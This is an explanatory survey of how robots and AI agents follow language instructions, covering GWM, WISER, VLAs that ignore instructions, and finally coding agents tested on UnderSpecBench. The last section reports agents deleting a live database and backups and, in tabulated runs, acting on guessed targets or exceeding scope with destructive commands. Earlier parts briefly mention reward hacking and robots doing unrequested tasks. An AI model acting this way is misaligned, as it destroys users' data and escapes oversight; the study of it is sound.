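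The researchers also tried leaving out the video, by training a small network to turn InternVideo2's embedding of the prompt directly into a code. On the Walker's seven tasks, the win rate fell from 91.4% to 65.7%, and for "Run like a human" it fell from five out of five to one. The video therefore improved the results, and it also gave users something to check.

More recent work applies behaviour foundation models to humanoid robots. *BFM-Zero* (2025) accepts movements to copy, goals and rewards as prompts. *Latent Jacobian Steer* (2026) searches its codes for ways to do tasks it wasn't trained on, such as lifting a shutter and passing underneath. The researchers specify a series of measurable results instead of a video: palms under the shutter, shutter raised, head and torso through, whole body clear, standing on the far side. They watch what the robot does and rewrite any definition that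 allows an unintended outcome.

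## How the Grounded World Model chooses actions from a sentence

The Grounded World Model (GWM), which Li and colleagues built in 2026, considers several movements the robot could make, predicts the result of each, and carries out the one whose predicted result best fits the sentence. RLZero instead turns the sentence into a video and then looks for behaviour that resembles it. GWM learns from recordings that contain no text, and it requires no further training to follow a new instruction.

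### From a sentence to a movement

Engineers call this kind of planning model predictive control: the robot predicts the results of several movements, starts on the best one, and soon plans again. In its basic form, GWM repeats these steps every second:

1. The system retrieves 12 candidate movements from its recordings, choosing those that begin with the arm's joints closest to their present positions. The sentence plays no part in this.
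2. A renderer draws each candidate as six pictures of the robot alone on a black background, seen from the position of the real camera. The six pictures cover three seconds.
3. The vision network of Qwen3-VL-Embedding encodes the drawings together with the current camera image. Qwen3-VL-Embedding is an existing model that embeds text, images and videos in one space, and GWM keeps it frozen.
4. A predictor, the only network that learns, estimates how the same vision network would encode a real video of those three seconds, in which the objects would move as well as the robot.
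5. The rest of the embedding model turns each prediction into a single embedding, which the system compares with the embedding of the sentence.
6. The robot executes the first second of the best match.

The cost of candidate n is

Cₙ = −cos(zₙ, z_g), where zₙ = B(P(E(o, R(aₙ)))) and z_g = B(l, E(o)).

Here o is the current image, aₙ is the movement, l is the sentence, R is the renderer, E is the vision network, P is the predictor and B is the rest of the embedding model. The robot executes the candidate with the lowest cost. Training adjusts only P, by minimising

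L = ‖P(E(o, R(a))) − E(o_future)‖²,

where o_future is the recorded video of what happened after movement a. Both sides of this comparison come from recordings, so nobody has to describe them.

GWM uses the cosine only to rank 12 movements that a robot has already made, whereas the 2023 humanoid had to learn to raise a similar cosine. GWM's approach leaves little room for reward hacking because its candidates probably don't include odd behaviour that happens to score well, but the robot can still pick the wrong candidate.

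### Adding language to a separate world model

Many world models for planning make predictions in the embedding space of a vision-only network, which cannot embed sentences. Another network then has to learn to map sentences into that space, usually from labelled examples.

In *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning*, Barbeau, Roy and colleagues (2026) describe LAGO, a system that uses one predictor for two purposes. Given an action, it predicts the next state. Given a sentence and a number between 0 and 1, it predicts the state at that fraction of the task, so 0.5 gives a target for the halfway point. It learns to predict these targets from demonstrations paired with instructions. Strohm, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves*, left their world model unchanged and trained a small extra network to turn a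 sentence and the current state into a goal state.

*Tiresias* (Wu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these efforts, needed far more text. It combined 142,987 episodes of robots, cars and game characters with 428,961 instructions, which a VLM wrote and people checked. Instructions that named landmarks, such as a parked van to pass, led to better plans than shorter or more elaborate ones.

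GWM needs no translation and no aligner like GenRL's, because it makes its predictions in an embedding space that also represents sentences. But its results depend heavily on the existing embedding model it uses.

### WISER: familiar movements, unfamiliar words

Li and colleagues built a simulated benchmark, WISER, to test whether a robot can apply movements it has learned to new words and pictures. Each of its 24 categories, such as fruit, logos or landmarks, has one scene for training and one for testing. Every scene contains four cubes and three images, and the robot has to put a particular cube on a particular image. That makes 12 tasks per scene, or 288 each in the training set and the test set.

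The layout doesn't change, so the same 12 movements are enough for every scene. The test scenes have new images, new cube colours and new ways of referring to both. For example, one training instruction mentions the logo of Ferrari, while a test instruction refers to "the fast food chain known for the golden arches".

The researchers compared GWM with ten vision-language-action models (VLAs). The VLAs trained on 1,728 demonstrations labelled with instructions, and GWM on the same demonstrations without the instructions.

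| System | Right cube (test) | Right destination (test) | Both (test) | Both (training) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GWM | 99% | 88% | 87% | 92% |
| InstructVLA, the best VLA | 79% | 51% | 47% | 89% |
| Average of the ten VLAs | 54% | 29% | 22% | 90% |
| GWM with numbers instead of drawings | 47% | 42% | 24% | 74% |

The VLAs had learned the movements, but in the test scenes they typically grasped the wrong cube or put it on the wrong image. Two of them succeeded in 8% of tasks, the same as picking one of the 12 movements at random. The images were recognizable enough for the general VLM on which InstructVLA is based, which pointed out the right destination in 81% of the test tasks when asked. InstructVLA itself reached the right destination in 51%, although reaching a place is harder than pointing it out.

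The comparison favors GWM in one respect, because its 87% result relied on a program that split each instruction into a picking part and a placing part, and switched from one to the other once the gripper held a cube. GWM's success rate fell to 73% when it received the whole sentence. InstructVLA scored 47% with the whole sentence and 30% with split instructions, so the fairest comparison is probably 73% against 47%. The same team designed the benchmark and the method, and ran each task only once.

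The version in the last row of the table used the same frozen embedding model and the same recordings, but a new network encoded each movement from a list of numbers. Its test score was almost as low as the VLAs' average, so preserving the embedding model's knowledge is not enough. The predictor also has to receive the movement in a form that the embedding model can already interpret, such as a drawing of a robot arm. Drawings also allowed GWM to switch robots without retraining. It succeeded in 83% of test tasks with candidate movements from a different arm, the xArm6.

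### What perfect prediction would achieve

To find out where the remaining errors came from, Li and colleagues replaced the predictions with encodings of real videos of each candidate. Test success rose from 87% to 93%, so a perfect world model would add only six percentage points.

They then repeated this test with other embedding models:

| Embedding model | Test success with real videos |
|---|---|
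| Qwen3-VL-Embedding, 8 billion parameters | 93% |
| WEMM-Embedding, 9 billion parameters | 88% |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding, 2 billion parameters | 33% |
| Perception Encoder, trained in the same way as CLIP | 0% |

These four tests gave the robot the same candidate movements and the exact results of each, and changed only the model that matched results to sentences. With a weak matching model, the robot cannot identify which movement the person asked for, even with this information. The humanoid experiment found a similar jump, in which only the largest CLIP model could be used to teach kneeling.

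Prediction is still essential. When the researchers removed the predictor and scored the drawings directly, success fell to 9%, because a drawing shows where the gripper goes but not where the cube ends up. DreamDojo, a model that generates full videos of the future, reached only 17%. Its videos looked plausible but often showed the robot grasping a different cube from the one the robot's commands would have reached.

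### Pushing, picking and placing

For tests outside WISER, Li and colleagues trained a second version of GWM on about 75,000 recordings of real robot arms and 35,000 of simulated arms, again without text.

In a simulated pushing test, three small cubes surrounded the arm's closed gripper, and the instruction named one of them by colour. The system generated its own candidate movements instead of taking them from recordings. It sampled 30 end points for a straight push, moved its search towards the best-scoring ones, and repeated this for five rounds. It pushed the named cube at least three centimetres in 153 of 300 trials. The system can therefore use the cosine to search for new movements, but much less reliably than to select from a list of good ones.

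The system did far better when separate software proposed complete grasps and placements. In a simulated scene with a banana, a puzzle cube, a bowl and two bins, it succeeded in all 70 trials. The 14 instructions included a reference to an object that was "neither a toy nor a container", a kind of negation that CLIP fails to handle. But each instruction was tried five times in the same scene, and mistakes tended to repeat, so the result is closer to 14 independent successes than to 70. The researchers had also chosen the camera after trying two. From the other camera, the banana looked small and lay in the gripper's shadow, and the robot failed every time it had to pick up "the yellow object". Averaging the scores from both cameras fixed this.

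On a real robot arm, GWM succeeded in 55 of 60 attempts, counting 30 picks and 30 placements separately. TiPToP, a planner that uses a VLM to locate objects, succeeded in 52. Five of TiPToP's eight failures came from one task, putting something into a yellow box, for which its geometry software could not find a plan. Excluding that task, TiPToP succeeded in 52 of 55 attempts and GWM in 51. The test is good evidence that GWM can identify objects from descriptions, but it does not establish that GWM does so better than an ordinary VLM.

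### Sentences compared with goal images

Planning world models have usually taken their task from a goal image, which shows how the scene should look at the end. A user can rarely supply one for a new task, because the image must show the result before the robot has produced it. A goal image also specifies more than the task requires. A picture of a mug in a drawer fixes which mug, where it lies, the lighting and everything else on the counter, and a planner that measures distance from the picture counts any difference in these as an error. The sentence "put the mug in the drawer" leaves those details open, and a sentence can also express a condition such as "any drawer without knives", which no single picture could.

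A goal image gives the planner an exact target. Strohm and colleagues compared goal images with sentences in SLIM, a simulated pushing game in which each scene comes with both. When the task was only to move to a coloured zone, their planner succeeded in 100% of trials with images and 84% with sentences. When it had to push an object into the zone on the medium and hard levels, it succeeded in 4% of trials with a single sentence and 25% with a sentence for each stage of the push. With a single goal image, it succeeded in 27% of trials on the medium level and 16% on the hard one. An image for each stage raised those rates to 62% and 55%. Part of the sentences' disadvantage may come from the small network that translated them, rather than from language itself.

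Barbeau and colleagues found that LAGO, which plans from a sentence, did better on long tasks than planners that used goal images, especially when the route curved around hazards. A picture of a distant goal offers little guidance for the next move, whereas LAGO predicts a series of nearer targets from the sentence. In both studies, intermediate targets made a large difference, whether they came from words or pictures.

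Li and colleagues also tested goal images in their simulated scene, using V-JEPA 2-AC, a world model from Meta that plans towards a picture. For each task, they gave it the final camera image from a successful attempt. It succeeded in 25 of 70 trials, which were all the trials with the bowl or the green bin. It failed every trial with the banana, the cube or the red bin. A robot that always picked up the bowl and always used the green bin would get the same score whatever picture it received, so the result is weak evidence about goal images in general. V-JEPA 2-AC also received its movements as numbers, the format that had greatly lowered GWM's score on WISER.

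### Showing the robot how

Some tasks are easier to demonstrate than to describe or photograph. In August 2026, the robotics company Generalist AI reported in *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* that its robot model could copy a new task from one demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds. The model succeeded in 59% of attempts on average across ten short tasks, such as opening jars and unzipping a pouch. After ten small training updates on five minutes of demonstrations per task, the average rose to 83%. These are the company's own figures for tasks it selected.

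The demonstration contains hand movements and sensor readings as well as video, so it can convey how to grip and turn something. Generalist AI gives the example of fitting two Lego bricks together, which is much easier to show than to describe. The company did not publish scores for the same ten tasks with spoken or written instructions, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

A demonstration also leaves unclear which of its features belong to the task, so the robot has to work that out, as it does with GenRL's video prompts. Generalist AI describes models that had trained only on putting one block into one bowl but sometimes went on to sort several blocks by colour. The company presents this as useful initiative, but someone who wanted only one block moved might disagree. An instruction such as "Move only this block" would make that clear in a way the demonstration could not.

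### When no candidate does the job

GWM can only choose among the movements it is given. On WISER, these were demonstrations of the 12 movements the tasks required, so one of them was guaranteed to work. If the instruction had been to push a cube off the table, none of them would have worked.

The Grounded World Model ranks candidate actions but doesn't require a minimum score, so a robot asked for a spoon in a room without one would still pick up whichever object scored highest.

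The proposals can also cause the robot to ignore part of a sentence. In the picking tests, the sentence determined which object the robot took, but a separate network chose the grasp based on how secure it looked. If told to "pick up the mug by the handle," the robot would therefore go to the mug, but "by the handle" would not affect its grip.

One alternative is to train a policy that produces its own movements. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this with RAW-Dream, described in *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models*. They trained a video world model on behaviour unrelated to the target tasks, which for the real robot included about four hours of people steering the arm however they liked. They then trained a VLA on each new task inside this world model. Qwen3-VL judged from the generated videos whether the robot had fulfilled the instruction, and an attempt earned a reward only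 if at least four of five answers were "Success".

Practice raised average success from 43.4% to 52.3% on 40 simulated tasks, and from 50.0% to 71.7% on four real-robot tasks. The world model and the judge needed no examples of these tasks, but the policy started from one demonstration per task in simulation and three on the real robot. Without demonstrations, the policy succeeded in only 3.7% of the simulated trials.

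Training against a judge again creates a risk of false positive rewards, which can come from the video model or the judge. Wang and colleagues therefore replayed the commands from each apparent success with fresh random noise in the video model. If the judge rejected the second video, they excluded the attempt from training. This check raised the simulated average from 49.4% to 52.3%. It can catch random errors, but not errors that the model or the judge makes every time.

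Results varied with the quality of the world model and the judge. On ten tasks with objects that the world model had never encountered, practice raised success by only 0.8 percentage points. On another ten tasks, the judge detected about a quarter of real successes, and about four in ten of the attempts it marked as successful were failures. The policy still improved by 8 percentage points on those tasks.

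### Instructions with more than one right answer

For each instruction, WISER accepts one cube and one image as correct, and usually only one of each fits the words. In one test instruction, the writers specified a "football (NOT soccer!)", so they had noticed that the word was ambiguous and clarified it in advance.

The benchmark still contains other ambiguous instructions. About a dozen test instructions ask for the cube "on the left side of" another cube. In the logo scene, that other cube is orange, and the order of the tasks implies that it is the rightmost of four. The other three are all on its left, but the benchmark counts only the nearest as correct. GWM picked the wrong cube in only about 1% of all test tasks, or roughly three, so it must have chosen the nearest cube for most of these instructions. Most people would probably interpret the phrase the same way. But if a user had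 meant the cube at the far left, GWM would have picked the wrong one without asking or warning them, because it has no step that checks whether more than one cube fits the description.

In these tests, a small gap between the two best scores was not a reliable sign of a wrong choice. In the simulated pick-and-place tests, GWM's choice for "the box that has the color of a tomato" scored only 0.007 above the alternative, and it was correct. In another test, GWM chose among the drawers of three cabinets and got five of six descriptions right. Its one error was for "the smallest cabinet", where it preferred the drawer of the middle-sized cabinet by 0.022. A robot that asked for help only when the gap was below 0.01 would have asked about the tomato-colored box, where its choice was correct, and opened the wrong drawer without asking.

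## Robots trained on labelled instructions that ignore the instruction

On WISER, the ten vision-language-action models (VLAs) did far worse in unfamiliar scenes than the Grounded World Model, although only the VLAs had learned from labelled demonstrations. Labels on a robot's own recordings can teach it directly which words go with which movements, but whether they do depends on what else the recordings contain.

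### How a VLA learns

A VLA starts as a VLM. Its makers then train it on demonstrations, usually recordings of people steering robots by remote control, each with an instruction such as "clean up the kitchen". From the camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and the instruction, the model learns to predict the demonstrator's next movements. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, write the objective as

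maximise E[ log π(a | o, C) ],

where a is a short run of upcoming commands, o is what the robot has recently observed, and C is the prompt, which in most VLAs is a single instruction. Their own model predicts 50 commands at a time, about one second of movement on most of their robots.

This objective scores only the movements. If the picture is enough to predict them, the model gains nothing by using the words. The picture often is enough, because people tend to collect data by repeating one task in one fixed scene. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, explain the consequence with Bayes' rule:

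p(a | v, l) = p(a | v) × p(l | a, v) / p(l | v)

Here v is the picture, l the instruction and a the action. The first factor describes the movements that the picture alone suggests, and the fraction is the correction that the instruction makes. Suppose that every demonstration with a cabinet in view has the instruction "open the cabinet". The instruction then has a probability of 1 given the picture, whatever the action, so the fraction equals 1 and

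p(action | image, instruction) ≈ p(action | image).

The same point can be put in terms of information. An instruction cannot tell the model more about the action than it adds to the picture:

I(l; a | v) ≤ H(l | v)

The right-hand side is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the scene. If 95 of 100 demonstrations in a scene show one task and five show another, this uncertainty is only 0.29 bits, and a policy that ignores the instruction still picks the right task 95% of the time. With 16 equally common tasks, the uncertainty is four bits, and the same policy is right about 6% of the time.

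### Training without the instructions

Lian and colleagues tested this by training a vision-language-action model (VLA) on pictures and movements alone. On 24 simulated tabletop tasks, it succeeded in 44.6% of attempts, compared with 47.8% for a model trained with instructions. They repeated the test on LIBERO, a standard simulated benchmark with four sets of tasks.

| LIBERO task set | Trained with instructions | Trained without instructions |
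|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

In the first three sets, each scene is paired with one task. In Goal, a scene with bowls, a stove and a drawer is paired with several tasks, so the robot cannot tell from the scene which one the user wants.

These results show that the words were mostly unnecessary, but not that a model trained with them ignores them. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence by testing VLAs that had been trained on LIBERO with instructions, but giving them none. OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 69.1% of attempts and π0.5 in 51.7%, while π0, an older model, succeeded in 18.5%.

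### New instructions in familiar scenes

Fang and colleagues then built LIBERO-CF (short for "counterfactual"). It uses the LIBERO scenes but gives the robot a different instruction that it could carry out there, such as picking up an object that was previously only background. Its 50 tasks cover different targets, longer sequences and objects missing from the LIBERO training data. The researchers ran each task 50 times and recorded whether the robot did the new task or the old one.

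| Model | Touched the object named | Completed the new task | Completed the old task instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |
| X-VLA | 37.3% | 13.8% | 39.3% |

Lack of practice could partly explain the failures at the new tasks, since the robots had few or no demonstrations of them. It doesn't explain the last column as well, because there the robots competently carried out a task that nobody had requested. This is a small case of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. The familiar object seems to attract the arm. When the researchers removed it from one group of scenes, the average success of three models on the same instructions rose from 20% to 40%.

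Their remedy, Counterfactual Action Guidance (CAG), predicts each movement twice, with and without the instruction, and exaggerates the difference:

a_CAG = a_without + ω (a_with − a_without)

Suppose the object the user wants is on the right. Without an instruction, the model would move the gripper 10 cm to the left, towards the familiar object. With the instruction, it would still move the gripper 4 cm to the left, so the instruction shifts the movement 6 cm to the right. Multiplying that shift by ω = 1.5 moves the gripper 1 cm to the left, and ω = 3 moves it 8 cm to the right. Fang and colleagues used 1.5 for most models and 3 for OpenVLA-OFT, which relied most heavily on the picture.

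The version that used a separate model, trained without language, for its second prediction raised π0.5's success on the new tasks from 13.2% to 21.7% and cut how often it completed old tasks instead from 60.9% to 36.2%. For OpenVLA-OFT, completion of old tasks fell from 78.6% to 41.0%, but success on new ones reached only 2.1%. Much of the benefit was therefore that the robots completed the wrong task less often, even when they still failed at the right one.

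A physical robot arm ignored instructions in the same way. The researchers trained π0.5 with 20 demonstrations of picking up the middle one of three identical cups, and one demonstration each for the left and right cups. When they asked for the left cup, the robot went for the middle one in eight of ten attempts without CAG and seven of ten with it. In another test, the robot had learned to put an apple and then a banana on a tray. When told to put only the apple there, it often added the banana too.

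More varied demonstrations helped at least as much as CAG. Across four of the neglected tasks, the robot succeeded in 8 of 40 attempts after one demonstration of each and in 22 of 40 after two. Adding CAG raised these figures to 20 and 30.

### Familiar words that trigger a memorised movement

A robot can also respond strongly to an instruction and still get it wrong. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a simulated task with a red object and a blue object, one above the other. During training, the word "red" went with a downward movement. The researchers then put the red object on top.

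GR00T-N1.6, a model from Nvidia, chose the correct object in 5% of attempts, whether the instruction named red or blue, while guessing would have given 50%. A score so far below chance means that the words did affect how the arm moved, but the model moved it in the direction each word had been paired with in training. Being-H0.5 made a different mistake in the same task, tending to take the upper object. It scored 95% for "red", which was now on top, and 45% for "blue", so the 95% alone would be misleading as evidence that it could tell the colours apart. With another arrangement, it scored 100% for "top" and 30% for "bottom".

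Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, separated the two errors in six VLAs. They first swapped the positions of the requested object and another object. Five models almost always closed the gripper where the requested object had been, and π0.5 usually did too. Either the scene or the instruction could have sent the arm there, so the researchers then kept a scene unchanged and asked for a different object in it.

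OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA went to where the scene's original task had happened. Zhang and colleagues call this a scene shortcut, and it is the collapse that Lian and colleagues describe. π0 and π0-FAST, and usually π0.5, went to where the newly requested object had stood during training. In this instruction shortcut, the model associates an object's name with a fixed location, and its behaviour comes closer to p(action | instruction).

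π0.5 had not lost the ability to find the object. After the researchers moved a wine bottle, the model's attention from the word to the image shifted to the bottle's new position, while the arm usually went to the old place. Inside the model, the instruction can influence movement through two routes. In one, the words affect how the model processes the image, which then guides the arm. In the other, they affect the movement directly. The researchers blocked each route in turn, in 200 attempts with moved objects:

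| Route blocked | Reached the moved object |
|---|---|
| None | 29 |
| Through the image | 0 |
| Direct | 64 |

Blocking the direct route made almost no difference when objects were in their usual places, and the robot reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts. Ordinary demonstrations therefore do not favor learning to locate an object by sight over memorizing its usual position.

Zhang and colleagues turned this finding into a remedy that needs no training. If v is the model's normal prediction while it generates a movement, v_g the part that disappears when they block the influence of object names on the image, and v_d the part that disappears when they block the direct route, the robot uses

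v + 5v_g − v_d.

On one set of tasks with moved objects, success rose from 16.6% to 40.8%. In a retest of CAG, the version that omits the instruction from the same model raised π0.5's success on three parts of LIBERO-CF from 12.3% to 17.9%, but lowered it on ordinary LIBERO tasks from 96.7% to 87.7%. With moved objects, CAG could make matters worse, because exaggerating the effect of the words also exaggerates whatever the model has wrongly learned from them. The robot reached a can of soup in 21 of 50 attempts without CAG and in 5 with it, mostly because it went for the butter that now stood in the soup's old place.

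### Data that make the words necessary

One way to stop a robot from guessing the task is to train it on different instructions in the same scene. Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *CAST* without new demonstrations. They showed recordings to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general VLM, and asked what else the robot could have done at certain moments. If a robot had turned right towards a hallway, the answer might be to go left to a door. A simpler policy, trained to follow commands such as "turn left", then generated the movement for that alternative.

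These counterfactual labels roughly doubled success in real-world navigation and in tasks where a robot arm had to choose among several objects. They made little difference when the arm had no such choice to make, as one would expect if the image alone had been enough to identify the task. Human judges considered only about 70% of the labels correct, so the variety of the labels apparently mattered more than their accuracy.

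In *RoboFollow*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026) built such variety into the training data from the start. Their 75 tasks share six starting scenes, with up to 16 tasks in each. The uncertainty about the instruction given the scene, H(l | v), is 3.78 bits, compared with 0.88 in LIBERO. They trained nine existing policies on these tasks and scored whether each robot chose the right object, place or action, even if it then failed to carry out the task.

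With this data, π0.5 could no longer do the tasks from the picture alone. In the scene that tests words such as "behind" and "to the left of", it scored 99.1% with instructions and 16.0% without. But when the researchers swapped the objects and kept the same instructions, π0.5's score fell to 45.5% and π0's fell from 98.2% to zero. The models needed the words, but seem to have used them largely as labels for memorised movements. In the scene that tests colour, size and shape, new combinations of familiar words reduced π0.5's score from 100% to 32.4%.

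Training on five wordings of each instruction instead of one raised a version of π0.5 from 41.5% to 53.0% when both the layout and the words changed. The experiments did not include training on more varied layouts, which would be the obvious way to discourage the model from memorising positions.

Increasing the variety of instructions without adding demonstrations makes the instructions harder to learn, because each has fewer examples. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025) isolated this effect in *DAIL*, using a small grid world with ten possible destinations. They assigned each instruction to a destination at random and varied the number of instructions from 1 to 512, while keeping the total at 1,024 demonstrations. Each instruction had an average of 64 demonstrations when there were 16 instructions, and two when there were 512. Agents usually reached the right destination when there were fewer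 than 16 instructions, but their success dropped sharply as the number grew. Doubling the size of the model did not prevent this.

The instructions in that experiment were arbitrary numbers, so nothing learned from one could help with another. Real sentences overlap in meaning, and a VLM has already learned much of that overlap, which should reduce the effect but probably not eliminate it. Xie and colleagues also tested written instructions in BabyAI, another grid world. Their method predicts the range of possible rewards instead of their average, and trains the agent to match whole recordings with their instructions. On the hardest type of instruction, putting one object next to another, success rose from 27.6% with a standard algorithm to 49.1% with theirs.

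### Larger and newer models

A robot policy can follow instructions poorly even when the VLM it is built on answers questions about the scene correctly. Guo and colleagues asked 20 questions about one of their scenes. Qwen3-VL, with 4 billion parameters, answered 19 correctly, while the VLM inside their trained π0.5 answered three. Yet after they swapped the objects, a policy built on Qwen3-VL scored only 6.3%, against 75.7% for π0.5. The gap may partly reflect other differences between the two policies, including how much robot data they had learned from beforehand.

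Lian and colleagues' training method also had mixed results. It rewards the model when its internal plan for a movement makes the instruction easier to predict than the picture alone does. In their simulated tests with unfamiliar scenes, this raised success from 55.2% to 66.5%. Guo and colleagues tried it on their tasks and again got 6.3% success with swapped objects. This may be because the method targets the scene shortcut, which their data had already made useless.

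The most encouraging results come from π0.7, released in April 2026. Ai and colleagues trained it on prompts with far more detail than one sentence per demonstration. The prompts can include the current step, a picture of the scene a few seconds later, the speed of the attempt, a quality score from 1 to 5 and a note of any mistakes. People supplied many of these labels.

In the next tests, the robot had to do the opposite of what it had practised. It had trained on putting rubbish in a bin and dishes in a tub, and now had to put the dishes in the bin and the rubbish in the tub. It also had to move food from a microwave to a fridge after training only on the reverse. π0.7 did much better than π0.5 and its successor π0.6 on both tasks. π0.7's success on the fridge task depended on a second model, which used what it had learned from internet images to turn the instruction into pictures of the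 next steps. GenRL and RLZero do something similar, but π0.7 was also trained with detailed labels.

Ai and colleagues report that π0.7's success rate is often above 90% on tasks in the training data and between 60% and 80% on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. They add that with so much data it is hard to tell which tasks are really new. They used their own physical tests, so the results don't show how π0.7 would score on LIBERO-CF or RoboFollow. Their company, Physical Intelligence, opened its latest models to outside developers in October 2026, which should make comparisons on these benchmarks easier.

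Even a robot that picks the right task may not do it in the way the user asked. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) found this limitation both in general VLAs and in models designed to follow instructions better. It suggests that the labels are the cause, because they usually describe the whole task while the movements change from moment to moment. Consistent with this explanation, Guo and colleagues found that when instructions specified a route or a final orientation, π0.5 completed 81.3% of the familiar tasks but none that combined the same requirements in new ways. The step-by-step labels in π0.7 address the mismatch between labels and movements, but they require more annotation.

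### What a high score measures

*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* compared three versions of a model that differed in their training before a final stage on LIBERO. One had no earlier robot training, one had learned from robot data, and one had learned from robot data and questions and answers about images. All three then scored between 96% and 98% on LIBERO, but a difference appeared when the surroundings changed. On CALVIN, where a robot receives five instructions in a row in an unfamiliar setting, they completed an average of 3.67, 3.86 and 4.09 instructions, respectively.

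A score of 97% on LIBERO is good evidence that a robot can reliably grasp and place objects in familiar scenes, but weak evidence that it follows instructions, because in three of the four task sets a robot can do nearly as well without them. The Goal set is a better test. OpenVLA-OFT scored 97.9% there with instructions and 10.0% without, so the instructions did determine which task it performed. But telling familiar instructions apart was enough to pass this test. When Zhang and colleagues moved the objects in Goal, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell to zero and π0.5's fell to 33.2%.

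Testing whether a robot follows instructions therefore requires at least two changes to an ordinary benchmark: giving a different instruction in the same scene, and giving the same instruction with the objects moved. Evaluators must also compare the final state of the room with the request. In most of its LIBERO-CF attempts, OpenVLA-OFT picked up an object and put it in a sensible place, which an observer who didn't know the instruction would have counted as a success.

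## Software agents given incomplete instructions

Many of the robots trained on labelled instructions failed because the words had too little effect on what they did. Software agents built on large language models have much less trouble with words. In a coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, a language model proposes a command, and the surrounding software, called the harness, runs it and returns the result, repeating until the model stops proposing commands. The model can usually interpret "delete the old branch", but it may not have enough information to tell which branch the user means.

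*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 incident at the company PocketOS. An agent was reportedly working on a task in the company's test environment, but the instruction did not confine it to that environment, and it deleted the live database and the backups. The researchers built a benchmark, UnderSpecBench, to measure how often agents make mistakes of this kind.

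### One task in 32 wordings

UnderSpecBench contains 69 families of system-administration tasks, such as deleting files, undoing a release or silencing an alert. Each family draws on a documented incident, a security flaw or the known behaviour of a tool. Within a family, the files, the tools and the correct safe action stay the same, and only the instruction changes. It varies in three ways:

- **Intent** has four levels, from an explicit action to a vague remark.
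- **Target** has four levels, from a unique name to a phrase such as "the old one", which fits several objects.
- **Possible damage** has two levels. The instruction places the action either on a contained system or on a shared or live one, where a mistake affects other people and nobody can undo it.

This gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 wordings per family, or 2,208 in all.

One family involves deleting stale branches, separate versions of a project's code that nobody needs any more. Suppose the user wants to delete a branch called login-test. The project also contains login-old, which belongs to a colleague, and several other finished branches. The wordings below are invented to illustrate the scheme.

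| What changes | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Nothing (fully specified) | "Delete the branch login-test from my practice project." |
| Target | "Delete the old login branch from my practice project." |
| Intent | "The branch login-test in my practice project is getting in the way." |
| Possible damage | "Delete the branch login-test from the project the whole company uses." |
| All three | "The old one is getting in everyone's way." |

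In every row, the agent should delete login-test and change nothing else. A program checks this by comparing the system before and after the run. An agent that deletes login-old has acted on the wrong target. One that deletes every finished branch, or uses a more destructive command than the task needs, has exceeded the scope. A run can contain both errors, and it counts as a safe success only if the agent completed the intended action and made neither.

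With the last wording, an agent could succeed only by guessing correctly, so it should ask. The agents ran commands without anyone's approval, and asking did not count towards safe success.

### How often the agents overstepped

Ji and colleagues tested three models, two of them in two different harnesses. The table shows percentages of all runs.

| Model and harness | Safe success | Wrong target | Exceeded scope | Either error | Asked | Refused |
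|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in OpenCode | 19.8 | 15.8 | 26.0 | 27.9 | 38.3 | 2.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code | 21.4 | 13.1 | 24.9 | 27.0 | 44.5 | 0.0 |
| Codex-5.1-mini in OpenCode | 25.3 | 20.3 | 31.0 | 32.2 | 10.5 | 2.5 |
| Codex-5.1-mini in Codex | 15.5 | 24.3 | 31.4 | 32.6 | 31.8 | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek-v4 in OpenCode | 36.8 | 31.8 | 44.4 | 46.3 | 1.7 | 0.0 |

All five made an error more often than they succeeded safely. The paper's headline figure, that agents crossed a boundary in 55.8–67.8% of runs, is calculated only from runs in which the agent acted. In most of the remaining runs, the agent asked a question or stopped after an analysis, a plan or a trial run.

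An unclear target caused by far the most harm. The next table covers only runs in which the agent acted. It compares the clearest wording with the least clear, or the lower possible damage with the higher.

| What changes | Safe success | Wrong target | Exceeded scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 67.9% → 8.6% | 9.6% → 75.1% | 31.4% → 87.0% |
| Intent | 50.9% → 29.4% | 31.9% → 50.4% | 47.3% → 66.3% |
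| Possible damage | 42.4% → 43.0% | 37.3% → 37.6% | 54.9% → 54.3% |

An agent can often work out what to do when the user names a branch and complains about it without giving an instruction. But if the user only writes "the old one", the agent has to choose among several branches, and in the logs, agents pick a plausible one instead of checking.

Vague targets made the agents only a little more cautious. They acted in 70.9% of runs with the clearest targets and 59.5% with the vaguest. Higher stakes made almost no difference: the agents acted in 65.5% of runs when the possible damage was low and 64.0% when it was high. Possible damage had only two levels, so this test is weaker than the other two, but the stakes made little difference to any of the five agents.

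How often agents exceeded the scope also depended on the type of system. They did so in 14.4–37.6% of runs on seven of the benchmark's nine types, 59.8% on tasks that control how software is deployed and how traffic reaches it, and 77.2% on tasks involving infrastructure and monitoring. Ji and colleagues attribute this to shared controls. An agent that edits a general rule to silence one alert can silence many others, whereas deleting the wrong file affects only that file.

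These rates do not predict how often accidents happen at companies, where people may approve commands and agents can draw on more background information. Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini are also small models, so larger ones may do better.

### When agents ask

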